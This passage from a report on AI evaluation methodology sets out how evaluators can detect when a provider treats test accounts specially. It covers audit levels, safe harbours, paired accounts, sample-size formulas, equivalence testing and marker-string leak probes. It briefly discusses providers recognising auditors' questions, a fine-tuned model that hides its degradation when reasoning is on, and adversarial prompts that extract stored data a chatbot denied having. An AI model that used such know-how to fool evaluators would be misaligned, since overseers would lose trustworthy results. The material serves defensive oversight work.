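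If the Commission uses these powers fully, it could investigate special treatment much more directly than other evaluators can. Source code could show whether a router uses the customer's identity, and access to the hosting infrastructure might show which model received a request. But a formal request reveals to the provider who is testing, so the Commission would still need to compare its results with those from ordinary accounts.

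Article 92 gives no rights to evaluators whom the Commission has not appointed. For example, a university group that suspects a provider of favouring a benchmarking firm can't use the article to obtain routing records. The requirements for evaluators under the Code were also unfinished in mid-2026. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence external evaluators should have.

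### What AVERI's audit proposal adds

In January 2026, AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini in an enclave, published a plan for auditing whole AI companies. The plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), includes several protections that the guidance above lacks.

Auditors should verify that the system they test matches the one customers use, including its configuration. The test environment should prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. The company should promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions and answers without the auditor's explicit consent. Auditors can plant canary data among the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them.

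How much an auditor can detect depends on the level of the audit:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Mostly direct evidence, on the assumption that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Access to all company activities and years of monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
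| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to detect deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. This test could catch a configuration mistake, but it would be less reliable against a provider that recognises the auditor's questions, because AAL-2 doesn't assume that kind of deception. The proposal projected AAL-4 for late 2027 at the earliest.

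It also recommends continuous monitoring and certificates that lapse when something important changes. Companies would warn auditors about upcoming changes, but this would work only if the companies recognized in advance that a change was important. The load-balancing change that worsened Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 seemed routine, so Anthropic might not have reported it. Regular automated tests through ordinary accounts would have been more likely to detect the fault, provided they sent enough requests.

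Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. For example, an auditor who finds an unexplained difference between two accounts and is refused the routing records could publish the refusal with the result. This would give providers a reason to keep and share these records.

### Legal protection for evaluators

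Safety evaluators deliberately send prompts that a provider's terms may forbid, so the provider could suspend their accounts or sue them. Fear of this can stop researchers from running a test or publishing its results. Auditors also tend to be much smaller than the companies they examine. They might avoid the riskiest systems because an unfavourable report could expose them to a lawsuit over a fall in the company's share price.

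Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect evaluators from legal claims and account suspensions if they test in good faith, report problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could offer this protection without a new law by promising in their contracts or on their websites not to retaliate. Software companies already make similar promises to researchers who report security flaws.

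This proposal requires testing under "disclosed rules of engagement", so it fits named evaluators better than those who use unnamed accounts. If evaluators also had to disclose their accounts, the provider could treat those accounts specially, which would invalidate the comparison with ordinary customers. But evaluators can disclose the rules without identifying the accounts, much as Artificial Analysis tells AI companies that it uses unnamed accounts but not which ones.

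A provider also can't exempt an unnamed account from suspension in advance, because it doesn't know which account to exempt. It could instead promise to restore the account if it is suspended, and not to treat the use of an unnamed account as a breach of its terms. This is compatible with what Brundage and colleagues write, since they allow a decision on whether someone met the conditions to come after the event.

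The provider would then need evidence that the account belonged to an evaluator. Otherwise, an attacker who was caught could claim to have been running a test. Before the test, the evaluator could send the provider a cryptographic digest of its account list combined with a long random number, so that the provider couldn't guess the list. Afterwards, the evaluator would reveal both, and the provider could check them against the digest. An independent body could also hold the list and confirm who the evaluator is. Neither method would excuse an evaluator who obtained dangerous instructions and leaked them. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

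### Misuse, security and cost

Providers have reasonable concerns about giving evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could also leak a method for getting past the filters. Evaluators who work for several companies might pass on what they learn to a competitor.

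Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each evaluator needs. They also suggest recording which files evaluators open and what they do. These records protect the provider but also help it learn an evaluator's methods, so an agreement should limit who can read them and how long the provider keeps them.

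Employees also have to set up and supervise evaluators' access, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work, though a small provider would probably still find it a burden.

Most of these objections apply to weights, special versions and internal documents. An evaluator who wants a clean slate needs much less, mainly a way to turn off account-specific features and a record of the model and filters that handled each request. The misuse concern still applies to account histories, but a provider could keep its account-level controls and tell the evaluator after the test which answers they affected. This would reveal little about how the filters work, and the evaluator could analyse those answers separately.

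## A set of guarantees and a worked isolation check

The table below lists guarantees an evaluator can ask for when negotiating with a provider. It draws on existing contract terms, incidents and experiments, but no provider, regulator or standards body has adopted it as a standard.

| Source of carry-over | What the provider guarantees | Evidence | Outside test | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
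| Account memory | One setting turns off memory, chat search, custom instructions and profile data | Log of all text added to the prompt | Marker strings; billed input tokens | Stored data that never surfaces in an answer |
| Caches | No sharing outside the evaluator's organisation, and no reuse of finished answers | Contract; cached-token counts in the log | Cache timing between two accounts | Caches that save no measurable time |
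| Routing and experiments | Every response identifies the model, server configuration and experiment group | Log | Paired accounts | Accuracy of the log; faults that affect everyone equally |
| Safety flags | Flags stay within the test project, and the provider reports every intervention | Contract; log | Harmless questions before and after risky ones | Interventions too small to change the score |
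| Recognition of the evaluator | The same service as ordinary customers, apart from listed exemptions | Contract with sanctions | Unnamed accounts | Recognition of the questions themselves |
| A switched or altered model | The tested weights and configuration are the public ones | Attestation that includes a hash of the weights | Model identification test | Anything outside the enclave, such as a router |
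| Earlier agent runs | Every run can start in a new container, and stored items have fixed lifetimes | Statement; log of container IDs | A file left by one run and looked for in the next | Traces on the open web |
| Stored test questions | No storage or training without consent | Contract; attestation if the test runs in an enclave | Planted facts put to later models | Copies that no later model memorises |

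A statement describes only what the provider intends to do, and a contract adds a penalty for not doing it. Logs record what happened to a particular request, but the provider writes them. Attestation relies least on the provider's word but also covers the least.

If a provider will grant only one of these, the evaluator should probably ask for the log. It bears on more rows than anything else in the table, and the provider must already record much of it to bill customers and fix faults. The outside tests are for evaluators who can't get a log or want to check one.

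### What audits of search engines worked out first

The paired-account test has a good precedent in an audit of search engines, published in 2013 and extended by Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Each time a participant's browser sent a query, two fresh accounts sent the same query at the same time. The rate at which the two fresh accounts got different results was the noise floor. Participants' results differed from a fresh account's more often than that, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing.

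Without the second fresh account, the researchers would have counted all the noise as personalization. Search indexes change by the minute, data centres return different results, results depend on location, and companies run experiments on their users. Hannák and colleagues dealt with the first three by sending queries simultaneously, to one fixed server address and from one network range. They couldn't prevent the experiments, so they used the duplicate account to measure the effect. An outsider can't choose which server handles a chatbot request, so an AI evaluator has to rely more on a duplicate account to measure noise.

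They also found carry-over between queries. When a user in Boston searched for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the second search brought up the chain's Hawaiian shops. To find out how long this lasted, they used one browser to search for a term, wait, and search for a second term, while another browser searched only for the second. When the wait was under ten minutes, the two result pages shared about seven results in ten. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, so they left 11 minutes between queries. The carry-over happened with and without a Google account, so logging out would not have prevented it. Bing and the search engine DuckDuckGo showed no such effect.

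*Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (Hoang et al., 2015) kept the 11-minute wait for its Google audit. That wait is too short for AI evaluations because commercial AI services keep state for much longer. Anthropic's record of a fallback lasts about an hour, OpenAI's caches can last 24 hours, some account restrictions last a week, and account memory has no fixed limit. Evaluators can still use the same method to find a suitable wait. They can send a priming prompt, vary the delay before a second prompt, and compare the answers with those from an account where the priming prompt was never sent.

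In the search audit, Hannák and colleagues also built accounts with the browsing, searching and clicking habits of different ages, incomes and ethnic groups. None of these histories had a measurable effect on the results; only being logged in and the location of the network address did. Yet real users' results had clearly differed, mostly because Google returned shops and services near places other than the location of their network address. A used account with a few days of scripted activity may likewise miss effects that would appear after months of real use.

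If no account with a real usage history is available, AI agents can build histories more cheaply than people can. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases its invented users on survey data and has a language model act for them. The audit compares accounts that share a persona, so the model's own tendencies should cancel out.

### Setting up the check

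Suppose an evaluator has run safety tests from one API account for six months and wants to know whether that account still gets the same service as a new customer's. The evaluator opens two new accounts on the same day, in separate organisations, with the same payment method and access level. All three accounts call the provider directly, using the same model name, region and settings, with automatic fallback turned off.

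If the new accounts are in the evaluator's name, a difference in results between the old and new accounts points to the old accounts' history. If they aren't, the difference could come from history or identity, and the evaluator would need a third kind of account to separate the two.

The test set has 1,500 questions that the model answers correctly about 70% of the time. For each question, a script puts the three accounts in random order and sends the question from all of them within about a minute. This keeps the sending order, an overnight update or a busy hour from affecting one account more than the others. Every account sends the questions in the same sequence, so any carry-over from one question to the next should affect all three equally.

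Waiting between questions is hardly practical here, because even 11-minute gaps would stretch the test to 11.5 days, and one-hour gaps to two months. The evaluator should instead choose the starting date carefully. Running the check the day after a hazardous-biology test, and again ten days later, would show whether account flags affect the results and whether that effect wears off.

The new accounts in this design don't stay new, since each has sent 1,500 questions by the end. If an account's history matters, the gap might shrink as the test goes on, so the evaluator should compare the first 500 questions with the last 500. Using thirty new accounts, with 50 questions each, would be better if the provider tolerates it. A second weakness is that sending identical questions together links the accounts in the provider's logs.

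Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison of two samples from one unchanged model a null test. In one of his fine-tuning experiments, he trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, and its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. When he switched its reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. An account served by a slightly altered model might likewise pass the isolation check with reasoning on, so it is worth repeating the check with reasoning off where the provider allows it.

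### How many answers it takes

The number of questions depends on the size of the gap that matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For two accounts that answer separate sets of questions, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here n is the number of answers per account, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and δ is the difference between them. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. To detect a fall from 70% to 65%, the evaluator needs

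n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,374

or about 1,370 independent answers per account.

Showing that two accounts are alike is a separate task with its own formula. The evaluator first chooses a margin d, the largest difference that would not matter. If both true rates are p, the formula behind Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, which are meant for clinical trials, is

n = 2 × (z₃ + z₄)² × p(1 − p) / d²

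The evaluator now has to rule out a gap in each direction. Each of these tests is one-sided, which makes z₃ 1.645. Either could fail by bad luck, so the 20% risk of failure is split between them and z₄ is 1.28. With both rates at 70% and a margin of five points,

n = 2 × 8.56 × 0.21 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,440

Other calculators give smaller sample sizes. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* doesn't split the 20%, and its formula gives about 1,040. At that size, two accounts with identical true rates would pass only about 60% of the time.

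Even 1,440 answers per account may be too few, because that figure assumes history has no effect on the score. If history lowers the score by two points, which is well inside the five-point margin, the check would confirm equivalence only slightly more than half the time. Narrowing the margin from five points to two would require about 9,000 answers per account.

Sending the same questions from every account reduces the number needed. Some questions are hard for the model whichever account sends them, and comparing scores question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If the scores on two accounts have a correlation of r, the required number falls to (1 − r) times the figures above, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 1,440 questions to 720. (Miller puts the reduction at a third for this correlation in a worked example, but his formula gives a half.) A small pilot on the two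 new accounts can provide an estimate of r.

### Why ten answers to one question are not ten trials

Asking 150 questions ten times each yields 1,500 answers, but less information than asking 1,500 different questions once each. If the model always gets a question right, the second to tenth answers add almost nothing. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. In that case, 1,500 answers to 150 questions would give an estimate of the model's success rate only as precise as 375 answers to 375 different questions.

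Using the same questions on both accounts cancels much of this, but not all of it. An account's history might affect only the 20 questions about poisons, and asking those same questions ten times would not show how it affects other questions on the subject. The remedy is to average the ten answers to each question, take the difference between the accounts, and treat the 150 differences as the data. Repeats then reduce the random variation in each difference, but the sample size is still 150.

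The same problem arises with questions that resemble each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the margin of error was three times what the ordinary calculation gave. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and, for this reason, counts them as one unit.

### Reading the result

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) argue in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that scientists routinely mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. A small or noisy test will usually find no difference, whether or not one exists. They recommend a pair of one-sided tests, under which the accounts are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The usual test for a difference instead checks whether the 95% interval excludes zero.

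Here are three invented results for the used account and one of the new ones, with a margin of five points and no allowance for pairing:

| Questions | Used | New | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66% | 70% | −13.1 to +5.1 | −11.7 to +3.7 | Inconclusive |
| 1,500 | 69% | 70% | −4.3 to +2.3 | −3.8 to +1.8 | Equivalent within five points |
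| 10,000 | 68.5% | 70% | −2.8 to −0.2 | −2.6 to −0.4 | A real difference, but within the margin |

An evaluator with the 200-question result could truthfully write that the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Readers would take this as a sign of isolation, even though the account might have lost 13 points. In the 10,000-question case, if the cause is history or identity, the clean-slate condition has failed, but by too little to matter for most purposes.

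The gap between the two new accounts shows how much scores vary without a difference in account history. If they score 70% and 71%, a one-point gap for the used account is unremarkable. If they differ by six points, something other than history is affecting the scores, such as an experiment on customers, and the main comparison can't be trusted. Attributing a gap to history still requires several accounts of each kind.

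The five-point margin is arbitrary. Drug regulators have a customary range for declaring two medicines equivalent, but AI evaluation has no similar convention. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to derive the margin from the decision at stake and to state it prominently. If an evaluator plans to report that one model beats another by three points, a five-point margin is too wide to be useful.

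Equivalence on one score doesn't rule out other changes. History could make 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right without changing the average. A distribution test on the text or a separate comparison for each sensitive subject might detect such changes, but each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, which the evaluator has to correct for. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, makes this correction for every pair of models it compares, including pairs a researcher might prefer to leave out.

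### Planting marker strings

A marker test detects text leaking from one session to another more directly than scores do. In one session, the evaluator mentions an invented fact that includes a random string, such as that the locker code for the Varnholt archive is 7QK-4482. In a new session, the evaluator asks for the code. The model has almost no chance of guessing it, so even one correct answer is strong evidence of a leak.

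Suppose the evaluator plants 300 different strings in 300 old sessions, asks for each one once in its own new session, and gets none back. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that zero cases do not prove the drug is harmless.

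The 300 trials have to be independent. Asking for one string 300 times mostly shows whether the product kept that string. Even 300 different strings in one account may all depend on one memory setting, so the bound applies only to that account on that day. The evaluator would have to spread the strings over many accounts to make a claim about the provider's customers in general.

The bound also applies only to the wording used in the probe. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) planted details of invented people in free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, then tried to retrieve them with several kinds of prompt. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, but revealed it in response to an adversarial prompt. Replika disclosed health details whenever a task required them, but never when asked for them.

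Jarin and colleagues also deleted the chat history and all saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five products still revealed something. The table gives the share of direct questions that recovered the planted detail, for accounts whose users had never asked the product to remember anything:

| Product | Chats deleted, saved memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
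| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who used only these questions would have cleared Gemini, yet adversarial prompts recovered 2.9% of the details after deletion. Copilot's result is odd because deletion cut its rate from 33.3% to 1.9% when the planted text contained phrases such as "remember this", so deletion may have worked in one set of accounts and not in the other. The study used only two invented people, and some of the recovered details, such as relationship status, are easy to guess, though others, such as a history of ulcerative colitis, are not.

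Random strings avoid the guessing problem, and two controls make the result easier to interpret. First, the evaluator should put the same questions to an account that never saw the strings. That account should recover none of them. Second, the evaluator should plant strings in an account with memory on, to measure how often the probe recovers a string the product has kept. If that rate is only 35%, zero recoveries in 300 trials are compatible with the product having kept nearly 3% of the strings.

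A marker test can't detect history that changes answers without being quoted in them. For example, it would miss a safety note that makes ChatGPT more cautious or a flag that sends the account to another model. The paired accounts are meant to catch these cases.

### What to report and when to ask the provider

A reader should be able to repeat the check or find fault with it. The report should include:

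- the number of accounts of each kind, their age, access level and earlier use, and whether they carried the evaluator's name
- the endpoint, region, dates and settings, including reasoning, and the model name that each response returned
- the number of independent questions, the number of answers to each, and how the evaluator ordered and timed the requests
- errors, refusals, timeouts and filter interventions, counted separately for each account
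- the margin, the reason for it, and proof that the evaluator chose it before the test
- the gap between used and new accounts with its 90% and 95% intervals, next to the gap between the two new accounts
- the exact wording of the marker probes, the number of strings, and the results of both controls
- what the provider promised, which logs it supplied, and which rows of the table nobody tested

The evaluator should fix the number of questions in advance rather than stop as soon as the result looks significant. If two accounts get identical service, an evaluator who checks after every 100 questions, up to 1,500, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a more than one in five chance of wrongly concluding that the service differs.

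The evaluator should stop at once if a marker string comes back, a response names a different model, or the provider consistently bills one account for more tokens on the same prompt, because more questions will add little. The evaluator should also stop if the provider restricts an account or if results from the two new accounts differ widely.

If a gap persists in a second run on new accounts, the evaluator also needs the provider's help to find the cause, which more prompts couldn't establish. After finishing every test that depends on unnamed accounts, the evaluator can send the provider the request IDs and times for perhaps 50 questions on which the accounts disagreed, and ask which configuration, experiment group and filters applied to each one.
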